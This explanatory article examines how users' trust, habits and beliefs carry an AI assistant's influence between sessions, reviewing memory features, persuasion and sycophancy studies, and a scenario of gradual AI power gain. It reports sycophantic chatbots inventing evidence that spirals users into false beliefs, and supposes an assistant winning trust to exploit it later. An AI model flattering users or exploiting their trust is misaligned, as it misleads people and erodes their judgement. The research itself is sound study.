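# Human-held continuity: how users' trust, habits and dependence carry an AI assistant's influence between conversations

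## What lasts between conversations, and who keeps it

AI assistants are programs that answer requests in ordinary language. They include general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and companion apps such as Replika, which offer a persona to befriend or romance. Many people use the same product for months or years, and most visits start a new conversation. *Human-held continuity* is anything the user keeps that links one conversation to the next, such as trust in the product, a habit of opening it, affection for it, a changed skill or belief, or a saved document. The term applies whether or not the software also keeps anything.

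### How a conversation starts

An assistant's text is produced by a language model, a very large mathematical function. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and which chatting does not change. Loomba and Leong (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, describe the idea that the model learns directly from each user as a misconception that is almost never true.

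The *context window*, the text a language model can take into account while producing a reply, does vary from reply to reply. It has a maximum size, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI counts the user's input, the model's output and any intermediate reasoning towards that maximum. Text outside the window does not affect the reply.

Even within one conversation, the model retains nothing from one message to the next. The application resends the earlier exchange each time, in full or in summary. DeepSeek's *Multi-round Conversation*, a guide for programmers, shows this with an example in which the user asks for the highest mountain in the world and then asks, "What is the second?" The second question means nothing alone, so the program sends it with the first question and its answer (Everest). Engineers call such a service stateless. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer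 of Kimi, warns programmers that if they give their age in one request, the model will not have it in the next. It adds that its consumer product, the Kimi assistant, is different, since a product can store a great deal even when the model inside it is stateless.

A *session* is one conversation with an assistant, from the first message until the user closes it or starts a new one. Within a session, the application keeps re-sending the transcript so that the assistant's replies can take earlier messages into account. When the user starts a new session, the application drops the old transcript and keeps only any standing instructions the developer or user has set.

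A *memory feature* changes that last step. It is software that stores information from past sessions and puts it into the context window of later ones. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, built a simple one for an experiment at Google DeepMind. At the end of each day they generated a new summary of everything a participant had discussed so far, and the next day they put it in the instructions the model received before the participant's first message.

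Commercial versions are more selective. ChatGPT's first memory feature, from 2024, was a list of facts that it saved mostly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without being asked. The version described in *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement, also revises entries as time passes, so that a planned trip becomes a past one. In OpenAI's promotional example, a user asks about flash equipment for underwater photography. Without memory, the reply is a general shopping checklist, while with memory it names the user's camera, housing and flashes and picks out a compatible part. The user typed the same words both times, but the model received different text. The stored text can also be wrong. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks where to buy a sponge cake for a friend, and the software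 then infers that the user no longer has the allergy.

### What "the system forgets" means

Here, a system *forgets* a user when nothing from that user's earlier sessions enters the context window of a new session unless the user puts it there. This definition is narrower than the everyday meaning.

Chats that an assistant can no longer recall may still be stored. Gemini's temporary chats don't carry over into later conversations, but Google keeps them for up to 72 hours, according to Android Authority. Microsoft tells office users of Copilot that their employer may retain temporary chats that neither they nor Copilot can access again. The model's tendencies also persist, because the same weights run in every session until the developer replaces the model. A model that tends to flatter its users will do so in the fiftieth session as in the first, even with no record of earlier sessions.

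By late 2026, most of the large assistants remember between conversations unless the user stops them. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* lists memory as on by default for all personal plans, including free ones, though Claude does not store sensitive subjects such as health or politics until the user allows it. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced that memory would also be on by default when the feature reached British users in 2026. Microsoft turns memory on by default in Copilot too. BGR reported in June 2025 that ChatGPT's saved memories were on by default everywhere except the EU. *Which AI assistant?*, a consumer guide by Vonk (2026), lists Grok and Perplexity as also having memory. Companion apps vary in how much they keep, but Replika has long stored facts about its users as part of its product.

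DeepSeek's app is the main exception. In August 2026 Chinese users noticed that the model's visible reasoning gave them nicknames, such as "the student who loves to ask why", and some wondered whether the company was building profiles of them. Sina's *DeepSeek国产AI助手“给自己取绰号”是什么原理?* (2026) relayed the company's answer that the nicknames are placeholders within a single conversation and that nothing carries over to another. The app does keep old transcripts, and reopening one puts its text back in the context window. But in November 2026, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026), some users saw a notice that they could no longer resume long conversations after seven idle days.

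Products that normally remember can also be used without memory. Anyone can open a temporary chat or switch the feature off, and in business accounts that predate 31 October 2026, Claude's memory stays off until each member turns it on. The assistant without memory is no longer typical, but it is still the useful case to think about, because any link between its sessions must come from outside the system. People still provide some of the continuity when memory is on, but their part is harder to see.

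### Where continuity can sit

There are five places to look.

| Place | What stays there | How it reaches a later session |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | General knowledge and tendencies from training | The same weights run every time |
| Stored memories | Facts, summaries and old chats tied to one account | Software puts a selection into the context window |
| The developer's logs and later training | Transcripts, for days or much longer | Through a new model, which all users then share |
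| Text the user keeps | Saved prompts, instructions, notes, finished documents | The user pastes or uploads it |
| The user | Trust, habits, attachment, skills, beliefs | The user comes back |

Chat logs carry influence between conversations slowly and impersonally. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that the company may use chats from personal accounts to improve its models when the relevant setting is on. One person's conversations could therefore slightly affect a model released later, but that model would not recognise the person, and everyone else would get it too. This use of logs does little to connect a conversation one user has on Monday with another on Thursday.

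In practice, the line between stored memories and the user's own text is blurred. The user writes a standing instruction, but the company stores it. By Vonk's count, ChatGPT limits these instructions to 1,500 characters on the free plan and 5,000 on paid ones. To use Google's import tool, the user asks a rival assistant to summarize what it has stored, then pastes the summary into Gemini. Gaertner (2026) points out in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that software, rather than a person, assembled the sample summary in Google's demonstration from months of passing remarks. Even so, the user carries the summary while it is on the clipboard. The practical test for whether something is human-held is whether it would still reach the next session through the user if the company wiped everything it held on the account.

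Gaertner also traces a change in how companies advertise memory. In February 2024, OpenAI presented it as a way for users to avoid repeating information. By April 2025, the head of Microsoft AI was promising that Copilot remembers "who you are". A user who believes Microsoft's promise comes back expecting to be known, and keeps that expectation however little the software has stored.

### Three sessions with an assistant that forgets

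Take an invented user, Owen, who has just started a job answering tenants' complaints for a housing association. His assistant has no memory feature.

On Monday Owen asks the assistant to draft a reply about damp in a flat. He spends twenty minutes checking the draft against the association's repairs policy, finds nothing wrong and sends the letter. Because the request worked, he saves it in a notes file. When he closes the window, the model's weights are unchanged and there is no memory entry. The developer may hold a transcript. Otherwise, all that has changed is that Owen has a new item in his notes and trusts the assistant a little more than he did that morning.

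On Thursday another complaint arrives, and this time Owen opens the assistant before the policy. He pastes in Monday's request, changes the details and reads the draft through once. Then he types a few lines about a colleague who has ignored two of his emails. The reply lists several possible reasons, including that she is leaving the work to him. This had not occurred to Owen, and by the evening he half believes it. He now has the beginnings of a habit and a belief he did not have at lunch, neither of which is held in the system.

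Three weeks later Owen sends a letter without checking it. He then asks for help with an email to the colleague, and describes her as someone who leaves her work to other people. The context window, empty when he sat down, now holds a guess from Thursday's session in Owen's words, and nothing in the text marks it as a guess or shows where it came from. The assistant takes the description as given. Owen has not looked at the repairs policy since the first week. A new colleague who had to look it up for every letter would know most of it by now, but Owen does not.

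### Influence, and how it might grow

An AI's *influence* on a person is any difference in what they believe, want, can do or do, compared with having no AI or a different one. A person can be influenced without changing. Owen never knew the repairs policy, but his ignorance of it still counts as influence if he would have learned it without the assistant. Influence can be good or bad, and Owen's letters may well be better than the ones he would have written alone.

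Owen's use is already *reliance*, which means acting on an assistant's output or handing it a task. It would become *dependence* if stopping caused him problems or distress. If he keeps using the same product for weeks or longer, and his earlier use shapes what he expects from it, he has a *standing relationship* with it.

Suppose the first session reduces the time Owen is willing to spend checking from twenty minutes to eighteen. If he still stops at eighteen a month later, that is *persistence*, an effect of one session that is still present at a later time. If the second and third sessions each take off two more minutes, that is *accumulation*, in which the effects of successive sessions add up to more than the effect of one. If the sessions take off two minutes, then three, then five, because each shorter check makes him less likely to catch the mistake that would have restored his caution,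 that is *compounding*, accumulation in which the effect so far makes the next session's effect larger. An effect can persist without accumulating, as it would if Owen stayed at eighteen minutes through fifty sessions. Accumulation requires each effect to last at least until the next session. Compounding can reach a limit, as it would here because checking time can't fall below zero.

*Steered accumulation* is accumulation pushed towards a particular outcome by a model's disposition, by training or by planning. Without such a push, effects can still add up, but this is drift. Suppose Owen's opinion of his colleague hardens because the model tends to side with whoever is typing. This is steering, and the opinions of other users who bring that model a grievance should harden too. If his opinion instead changes with his mood and a few chance phrasings, it has drifted. This kind of steering doesn't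 require a plan or a memory, because the model has the same tendency in every session.

Human-held continuity matters because of one way AI could go wrong, in which AI systems gain influence slowly, through many small changes in what people believe and what they hand over, rather than by suddenly seizing power. This seems to require something that lasts from one conversation to the next, which a model whose context window starts empty does not seem able to provide. But an assistant's lack of memory rules out this sort of failure only if the user keeps nothing from the conversations either.

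How much the user's side can carry depends on three things that are easily confused: whether effects last, whether they build up, and whether they build up in a particular direction. To test whether effects last, researchers have to go back to people after a gap and compare them with others who used no assistant, or a different one. To test whether effects build up, they have to compare many sessions with few, over long enough to see whether the effect levels off. Akbulut and colleagues found that people felt closer to a chatbot over five daily sessions even when it kept nothing between them, but that closeness could still have levelled off in the second week or returned to its starting point a month after the last session. To show that effects build up in a direction, researchers would have to find that many users move the same way, not just change a lot, and that a model with a different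 disposition moves them differently.

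## How effects can add up when only the user remembers

An assistant without memory starts every session in the same state, but what Owen types on Thursday, and how closely he reads the answer, depend partly on what happened on Monday. Because Owen remembers, he and the assistant together form a process in which earlier sessions affect later ones.

### A stock that drains and refills

The simplest model of this process treats an effect as a stock, like water in a leaking tank. Let S(t) be the size of the effect just after session number t, compared with how the person would have been without the assistant. Then

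S(t+1) = r·S(t) + g

where r is the share of the effect that survives until the next session, and g is the push that each session adds.

Suppose 0.9 of the effect remains from one session to the next (r = 0.9), each session adds 1 (g = 1), and the user starts from zero. The effect is 1 after the first session, 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 after the second, and 2.71 after the third. Growth slows because a tenth of the effect is lost between sessions, and that loss gets larger as the effect grows. The effect levels off at 10, where the loss equals the 1 that each session adds. If r is 0.5, it levels off at 2. In general the plateau is g/(1 − r), which rises steeply as r gets close to 1 and would be 100 at r = 0.99 with the same g.

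An effect persists if r is above zero, and it accumulates only if g also stays above zero after the first session. When someone stops using the assistant, g is zero and the stock shrinks. At r = 0.9, an effect of 10 falls to about 3.5 by the time the user would have had ten more sessions.

The value of r depends on how long people stay away. If a tenth of an effect fades each day, someone who returns daily has an r of 0.9, while someone who returns weekly has an r of 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 0.48. The same person could therefore reach a plateau of 10 with daily visits or about 1.9 with weekly ones. A habit that brings a user back sooner can also strengthen the other effects that sessions leave behind, because it raises r for all of them, even if no single session has a larger effect than before.

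Real effects fade at varying rates. In an experiment in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked about politics with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their views remained a month later. At that rate, about a ten-thousandth would be left after ten months. But in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the average effect fell from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, about a seventh of its original size, after a median of ten months. The two studies differ too much for a careful comparison, but the gap between the projected and measured remainders is so large that fading probably slows down, with most of an effect gone within weeks and a small remainder lasting much longer. For someone who asks a chatbot about politics twice a year, that remainder is nearly all that can add up.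 The value of r also depends on what the user is keeping. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports a small experiment in which moral judgements that a chatbot had shifted showed no measurable fading after two weeks.

### When the push grows

So far, each session has pushed equally hard. To represent compounding, we can make the push grow with the effect, so that g = 1 + b·S, where b is the strength of the feedback. The effect now levels off only if r and b add up to less than 1. With r at 0.9 and b at 0.05, the plateau doubles to 20. At b = 0.1, the feedback exactly replaces what fades, and the effect grows by 1 every session until something outside the model limits it. If b is any higher, each step is larger than the last.

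| Share kept (r) | Feedback (b) | After 5 sessions | After 12 | After 50 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.1 | 7.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 9.2 | 18.5 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 5 | 12 | 50 | None |

Compounding can therefore level off too, and it is hard to detect early. The three versions with r = 0.9 are still close together after five sessions, the length of the Google DeepMind experiment on closeness to a chatbot, and ordinary variation between people could easily hide the difference. Longer studies are better at detecting it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering AI, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with an AI had twelve conversations over three weeks, and the analysis tested whether the differences between the groups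 changed over time. A gap that widens from week to week is a sign that the effect is accumulating rather than just persisting at the size it had in the first week.

Economists have estimated a version of the stock model from real behaviour, though for social media rather than AI. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on social media, YouTube and web browsers on their phones. They paid a random quarter of the participants to cut down for three weeks, and this group used the apps 56 minutes a day less than the others. The group still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

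The researchers estimated from this pattern that about 0.30 of the stock of past use carries over from one three-week period to the next (r in the notation above), and that a larger stock leads people to use the apps more (b is about 0.34). The sum of r and b is 0.64, well below 1, so the habit levels off. The feedback still roughly doubles the long-run effect of temptation, which the researchers estimate would add 24 minutes of use a day alone but adds 48 with the habit it builds.

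In a later brief for Brookings (2026), the researchers describe habit formation as compounding people's problems with self-control. Their data support persistence better than compounding. The researchers also gave some participants a tool for setting time limits. Under their model, the tool's effect should have grown over the twelve weeks as the old habit weakened, but it shrank slightly. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people may have lost some of their motivation to use the limits.

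The clearest account of how a chatbot's influence can grow is theoretical. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of a user who begins undecided between a true and a false answer. In each round she states an opinion, choosing each answer with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The bot replies with a piece of evidence, and she updates her belief by the rules of probability, assuming the bot is impartial. A sycophantic bot, meaning one biased towards agreeing with its user, picks or invents evidence for the opinion she just stated.

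Every reply changes her odds by the same factor, 1.5, but as she becomes surer of an answer, the next reply is more likely to favour it. Replies favour each answer equally often while she is undecided, but once she is 90% sure, nine in ten of her statements, and so nine in ten of the sycophantic replies, favour the answer she already prefers. She goes from undecided to 99% sure once twelve more replies have favoured one answer than the other. With a bot that always flattered, half of the simulated users became at least 99% sure of the false answer within 100 rounds. A bot that invented evidence at random misled fewer of them, because its errors didn't depend on what the user believed.

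Chandra and colleagues set the 100 rounds in one conversation. But their bot uses only the user's latest statement, so 100 separate sessions would give the same result as long as her belief didn't fade between sessions. If it did fade, she would need more rounds to reach that result, or might never reach it.

Feedback can also turn a small early difference between users into a large one. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, modelled a learner whose skill grows with practice and decays when an AI does the work. If the learner always delegates the same share of tasks, skill settles at the same level regardless of where it started. If the learner delegates more whenever the AI does better, there are two possible end points: full skill with no delegation, or no skill with full delegation. In their standard example, the AI is half as skilled as a perfect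 performer, and two learners start out exactly as skilled as the AI. The one who initially delegates slightly less than a third of tasks ends with full skill, and the one who delegates slightly more ends with none. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, find a similar split in a different model. Huang and Vishnoi did not fit their model to data, so it shows that small early differences could matter this much, but not whether they do.

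### More than one stock

Owen's sessions have affected his trust, his checking, his knowledge of repairs and his opinion of a colleague all at once. Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues (2026), in *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind*, propose a framework for keeping track of such changes. They call what a person carries forward from a history of AI use the *residual human state*, and write it as a list, or vector:

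X = (C, J, R, M, B, A)

C is the user's competence without help, J is judgement, R is the tendency to rely on AI, M is motivation and insight into one's own performance, B is any biases the user has picked up, and A is agency, or practical control. Researchers would measure only the entries that matter for a given job.

A second equation describes how the list changes. The state after a session is a function of the state before it, and that function depends on the AI system, how it delivers help, the task and the time that passes. The stock model is a special case in which the list has one entry and the rule is linear. A memory feature would count as part of the AI system. Without one, the user's state carries the history of past sessions forward. The framework also separates this state from the quality of the work, since Owen's letters can improve while C stays the same.

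People with the same accuracy score can differ in how well they complement an AI. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human-AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which two histories of learning both leave people with 68% accuracy when they work alone, but people with one history can cover more of the AI's mistakes than people with the other. The best way to divide the next task between person and AI differs between the two cases.

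The order of sessions can also matter. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe a test for this, in which people go through two kinds of session, A and B, in both orders to see whether they end up in the same state. Even in the simple stock model the results differ, because the earlier push has had longer to fade. At r = 0.9, a push of 3 followed by a push of 1 leaves 3.7, and the reverse order leaves 3.9. That difference shrinks with every later session. A more lasting difference arises when the first session changes how the person handles the second. Suppose the assistant gets one of Owen's letters badly wrong. In the first week he is still checking everything, so he catches the mistake and stays careful. If it happens in the fourth week, he sends the letter without noticing the mistake and learns nothing from it. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues leave it to future research to establish whether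 effects on people accumulate or depend on order in this way.

### The comparison group moves too

The framework defines an effect as the difference between a person's state after one history and the state the same person would have reached after another. Nobody can live through both, so researchers compare groups. The second history could involve no AI, a different assistant, or the same assistant helping in another way.

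r is harder to measure because both groups keep changing after the sessions end. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which a chatbot tried to correct people's false beliefs about psychology while a comparison group had a neutral chat. At first the groups' belief in the myths differed by 36.6 points on a 100-point scale. Two months later the gap had narrowed by 15.8 points, but only 6.0 of those points came from a rise in the corrected group's belief. The other 9.8 came from the comparison group, whose belief had fallen without any correction. Under other assumptions about the people who dropped out, the comparison group's share of the narrowing ranges from 39% to 64%. The change in the gap alone would make it look as if people had lost more than two-fifths of the correction.

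So r over two months is 0.57 if calculated from the gap, but 0.84 if only the corrected group's own rebound counts as loss. Because influence is a difference from what would have happened otherwise, 0.57 is the right measure of how much influence survived. The higher figure better reflects how well people retain what a chatbot has told them.

A gap can also widen because the comparison group improves. If Owen's knowledge of the repairs policy stays the same while colleagues without an assistant learn a little more each week, the assistant's influence on his competence keeps growing, but a study that tested only Owen would find no change.

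### What the simple model leaves out

Owen also talks to colleagues, reads emails from tenants and attends training days. Some of this will undo the assistant's effects on him, which means a lower r in the model. The assistant may also replace some of these other influences, if he asks it questions he would once have asked a colleague.

Many effects also have a ceiling, since a person can't be more than certain. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) builds this ceiling into its simulation, where a person's new trust is 0.6 times their old trust plus 0.4 times the AI's confidence in its latest answer. This is the stock model with r = 0.6, but because the two weights sum to 1, trust moves towards the AI's confidence and never overshoots it. The weights are assumptions that nobody measured in people.

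A user can also learn to resist, which makes b negative. With r at 0.9, a b of −0.1 halves the plateau from 10 to 5. There is some evidence that people do this. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants got feedback over four trials, and the success rate of an assistant set up to be unhelpful fell from 56% to 35%, though it still persuaded people more often than chance on the last trial. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knows that the bot may be flattering her. She is misled much less often, but a bot that flatters in 10% to 50% of its replies still misleads her more often than an impartial one. When it flatters more than that, she tends to notice.

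People can learn to resist an assistant that is often wrong only if they find out that it was wrong. Participants in the experiment got feedback as they went along. Owen gets feedback only when a tenant complains about a letter or when he checks one himself, which he now seldom does.

### What a memoryless assistant cannot do

In the study of robots and other automated decision-makers, a *memoryless policy* is a rule that chooses each action from the current observation alone. Such a rule can fail when different situations look the same. A robot in one of two identical corridors can't tell whether the printer is to the left or the right unless it remembers how it got there. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* calls this the problem of hidden state. *Perseus* (2011), which presents a planning method for such cases, says the robot therefore needs some form of memory to choose well.

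An assistant's observation is the text in its context window. Suppose two people paste in the same request for a letter about damp. One is new and will check every line, while the other has done this a hundred times and will send whatever comes back. The wording of the replies may vary by chance, but the assistant has no basis for treating the two people differently. It can't give the second person less help so that he gets some practice, or warn him about a mistake it made last week. It also can't carry out a plan in stages, such as winning someone's trust and exploiting it later, unless something in the text shows which stage it has reached.

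The text of a conversation often contains some information about earlier ones. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) restates an older result that a memoryless rule with access to an external memory can do what a rule with its own limited memory can do. Users who describe past sessions act as such an external memory, though they forget things and choose what to include.

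When the system keeps no memory of past conversations, the feedback b has to pass through the user, either through what he types, such as Owen's description of his colleague, or through how he treats the reply. A draft with a mistake affects a user more once he has stopped checking, even if it is word for word the draft he would have received in his first week. A memory feature adds a third path, because the system can then respond to parts of the user's history that he has left out.

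## Experiments that turn the assistant's memory on and off

Researchers can separate the software's role in continuity from the user's by randomly assigning people to an assistant that remembers past conversations or one that doesn't, then seeing what still develops without the memory. If people grow close to a chatbot just as fast when it starts afresh every day, its memory doesn't explain why the closeness lasts from one session to the next.

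### Four weeks with warmer and colder chatbots

For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The sample was representative of the census by age, gender and race. They mainly studied what happens when a chatbot acts as if it wants a relationship, by joking, claiming feelings and experiences, and showing a personal interest in the user. They controlled this behaviour with a steering vector, a list of numbers added to the model's internal calculations to push its replies towards or away from a trait. Each participant talked to the same one of five versions throughout, ranging from very warm to very cold.

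The researchers also randomly assigned the conversation topic and whether the chatbot had memory of earlier sessions. About half the participants talked about their emotions and personal lives, and the rest debated British policy. For 999 people, another model summarised each conversation, and from the second day on the chatbot received the summaries as part of its instructions. For the other 997, the chatbot started every session without any information from earlier ones.

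In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings had fallen slightly for the warm versions and risen slightly for the cold ones. People did not find the warm versions more helpful at any stage.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which Kirk and colleagues use as their measure of separation distress. Warm versions raised this rating by 6 points on average. It also rose by 1.9 points a week across all conditions, and faster with the warmer versions. Participants' sense of being understood fell by 1.7 points a week, though it stayed higher with the warm versions.

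The rise in separation distress is weaker evidence that attachment builds up over sessions than it looks, because most of the rise came in the last week. On the first three Fridays people were stopping until Monday, but on the fourth they were stopping for good. They may have become more attached with every session, or they may have reported more distress only because the last break was permanent.

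A test of behaviour avoids part of this problem. At the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and let them choose between saying goodbye to the chatbot and finishing at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money, but 44% did it. Kirk and colleagues compared them with 1,506 other people who had only a single session with the chatbot before facing the same choice. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month, which implies that a little under 30% did so after one session. Overall, participants were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to warm versions than to cold ones, partly because many also said goodbye to the coldest version.

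The single-session group came from the same pool of volunteers, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to one session or a month of sessions. People willing to talk to a chatbot every weekday may have been more inclined to say goodbye to it from the start.

Timing complicates other comparisons between the groups. After a month of daily sessions, people who had used warm versions were more inclined to seek AI companionship (by 5.8 points) and to believe that AI is really conscious (by 4.9 points) than people who had used cold ones. Neither difference was detectable in the single-session group. But that group answered a month after its only conversation, while the daily users answered on their last day and were not asked again a month later. The contrast could mean that the effects of repeated sessions add up, or only that the daily users had just been talking to the chatbot.

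Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals. They estimated for each participant whether liking and separation distress were rising or falling over the month:

| Liking | Separation distress | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | 45.2% |
| Falling | Rising | 23.0% |
| Falling | Falling | 18.1% |
| Rising | Falling | 13.8% |

They describe the 23% who liked the chatbot less but missed it more as showing signals of dependency formation. These signals fall well short of a diagnosis, because any upward trend counted, however slight, and the last Friday pushed many trends upwards. The comparison between versions is more informative, since everyone faced the same last Friday. Warm versions put about one extra person in 23 into this group. The difference was one extra person in 11 between people who talked to a warm version about their emotions and those who debated policy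 with a cold one.

Warmth had no measurable effect on people's emotional or social health over the month. Engagement, attachment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the moderately warm setting, which was half as strong as the warmest. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was already a little over halfway from the unsteered model to that peak.

### What memory added

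Participants could tell whether the chatbot had memory. Those whose chatbot had memory gave an average rating of 83.6 out of 100 when asked whether it seemed to remember their previous conversations, compared with 33.0 among those whose chatbot had none. Kirk and colleagues conclude that memory improved some markers of the relationship but mostly had no detectable effect.

| Rating, out of 100 | Warm versions compared with cold | Memory compared with none |
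|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | No detectable effect |
| Likeable | +5.4 | No detectable effect |
| Helpful | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 | +3.0 |
| AI seems conscious | +11.0 | +4.5 |

Both effects of memory in the table concern how people saw the chatbot. Someone who sees it as a friend rather than a tool may come back with different expectations, so these effects could matter later even if they did not make the conversations more enjoyable at the time. But the chatbot's warmth shifted the friend rating almost five times as much as its memory did. That rating leveled off within the first week.

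Warmth may partly explain why a chatbot that remembered nothing still scored 33. Among people whose chatbot had no memory, those with warm versions rated it 13 points higher for seeming to remember them. Kirk and colleagues suggest that a warm manner creates an illusion of personalisation, which would leave less for real memory to add. If so, part of users' sense of being remembered doesn't depend on stored information.

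These results concern attachment and perception. Participants also discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot every week and talked with it about donating part of a bonus, but Kirk and colleagues reserved those results for a separate paper. The trial therefore doesn't yet show whether memory makes a chatbot better at changing beliefs or behaviour.

### Five days of relationship advice

In the Google DeepMind experiment, Akbulut and colleagues mainly studied the effect of memory. Their 992 participants spent 15 to 20 minutes a day talking to a chatbot about personal relationships. For one group, the chatbot had no information about the participants. For another, it received a running summary of their earlier conversations. For a third, it received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire that everyone had filled in beforehand, covering personality, work, hobbies, politics and major life events.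 The profile let the researchers distinguish the effect of remembering earlier conversations from the effect of having a lot of information about the user.

In the group without memory, closeness grew by about 0.15 points per session, and the other two groups' rates were not detectably different. Averaged over the week, closeness was 4.16 without memory, 4.18 with memory and 4.22 with the profile. People in all three groups also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful, became more willing to take its advice, and described their conversations as more intimate. By the end, they found it more acceptable to seek advice, care and friendship from chatbots, and much more acceptable to tell them intimate things.

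People who had used the chatbot with memory, or with no information about them, became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. The group whose chatbot had a profile built from questionnaire data did not show the same decline. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot using such data feels more like a machine, and so replaces human advisers less easily. That would not explain why the chatbot with no information had the same effect as the one with memory.

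Some of the growth may not have come from repeated use. The five daily topics moved from the ideal relationship, through personal boundaries and an old hurt, to planning a difficult conversation, so people may have felt their talks becoming more intimate because the topics did. The study also had no group that answered the same questions every day without using a chatbot. Neither problem affects the comparison between groups, because they all had the same topics and questions. Memory made little difference in that comparison.

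Participants whose assistant had memory began to reveal more about themselves. The number of pieces of personal information in people's messages rose by about 0.25 a session with memory and 0.16 without it. The memory group did not report deeper conversations, so they may not have noticed that they were saying more. Revealing more also gives the assistant more to store, which could make its later replies more personal and lead people to reveal still more. The five-day experiment was too short to tell whether this cycle develops.

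After the last session, participants did a task in which the chatbot proposed unusual uses for a household object. Those whose chatbot had memory accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but no more of its impossible ones. This looks more like openness to reasonable ideas than blind trust. Other results were less favorable to memory. By the end of the week, the memory group was less likely than the group without it to think it acceptable to seek advice or care from a chatbot.

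All of these differences came from exploratory analyses, which Akbulut and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. When researchers compare groups on dozens of measures, a few differences will usually turn up by chance. The faster growth in disclosure still needs a study designed to test it, but it is the most plausible difference, since a chatbot that brings up an argument the user mentioned yesterday gives them a reason to say how it turned out.

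On the first day, people in the memory group were less willing to take the chatbot's advice than people whose chatbot had no memory, although there was nothing yet to remember. The wording of the instructions probably explains this. The chatbots with memory or a profile had long instructions about tailoring replies to the user, and the chatbot without information did not. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote. In their discussion, they also suggest that people resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon, but the chatbot with memory had no information about anyone on the first day.

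Those instructions stayed in place all week, so every comparison between memory and no memory also compares two sets of instructions. One instruction was not to tell users about the stored summary. Commercial products often advertise their memory, and users who know that a product keeps a record of them may react differently from users who only notice that its replies suit them.

### Feeling remembered

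A memory feature can only affect how a user feels about the assistant if the user notices it, and users sometimes think the assistant remembers them when it doesn't. It helps to distinguish actual memory, the information from earlier sessions that reaches the context window, from perceived memory, the user's impression of being remembered.

In *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points*, Sumida, Saeki and colleagues (2026) tracked perceived memory from day to day. They had 24 university students talk to a voice agent called InteLLA for about five minutes in each of ten daily sessions. The agent's memory was always on. It began every conversation after the first by referring to an earlier one, and searched past conversations for relevant material as the student talked.

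The store of past conversations grew every day, but on average the students did not feel more remembered. They rated the agent's memory higher when they had enjoyed the previous session more than usual or the agent had felt more familiar in it. A rating one point higher on a seven-point scale predicted about 0.17 points more comfort with disclosing personal matters in the next session. Feeling remembered was linked to later enjoyment only indirectly, through disclosure.

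How natural and pleasant the conversation felt was strongly associated with enjoyment on the same day but, unlike feeling remembered, did not predict anything about the next session.

This is some evidence that memory matters, but it comes from correlations over time among 24 people, and there was no version of the agent without memory. Half of the perceived-memory score came from agreement that the agent "understands me", which people could feel about a chatbot with no stored information. The results fit a loop in which enjoyment makes people feel remembered and feeling remembered makes them open up, but that loop might depend on actual memory, the user's goodwill, or both.

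The effect of a lapse is clearer in the interviews, where one student said that the agent forgot their cat's name and asked the same questions again. The student kept using it afterward, but for "speaking practice rather than trying to build a relationship". Forgetting can disappoint people when an assistant usually remembers. If the agent had never remembered anything, the student might not have expected it to know the cat's name.

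In *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support*, Quan, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 19 adults PAIR, a companion meant to help them manage their emotions, for 14 days. PAIR stored personal details, earlier conversations and users' corrections. Twelve participants said it had forgotten something they had told it, and nine said that their corrections did not last or that they had given up correcting it. One participant, who had explained a situation that morning, complained, "I have to list it all over again." With others, PAIR made the opposite mistake and treated things they did occasionally as fixed habits.

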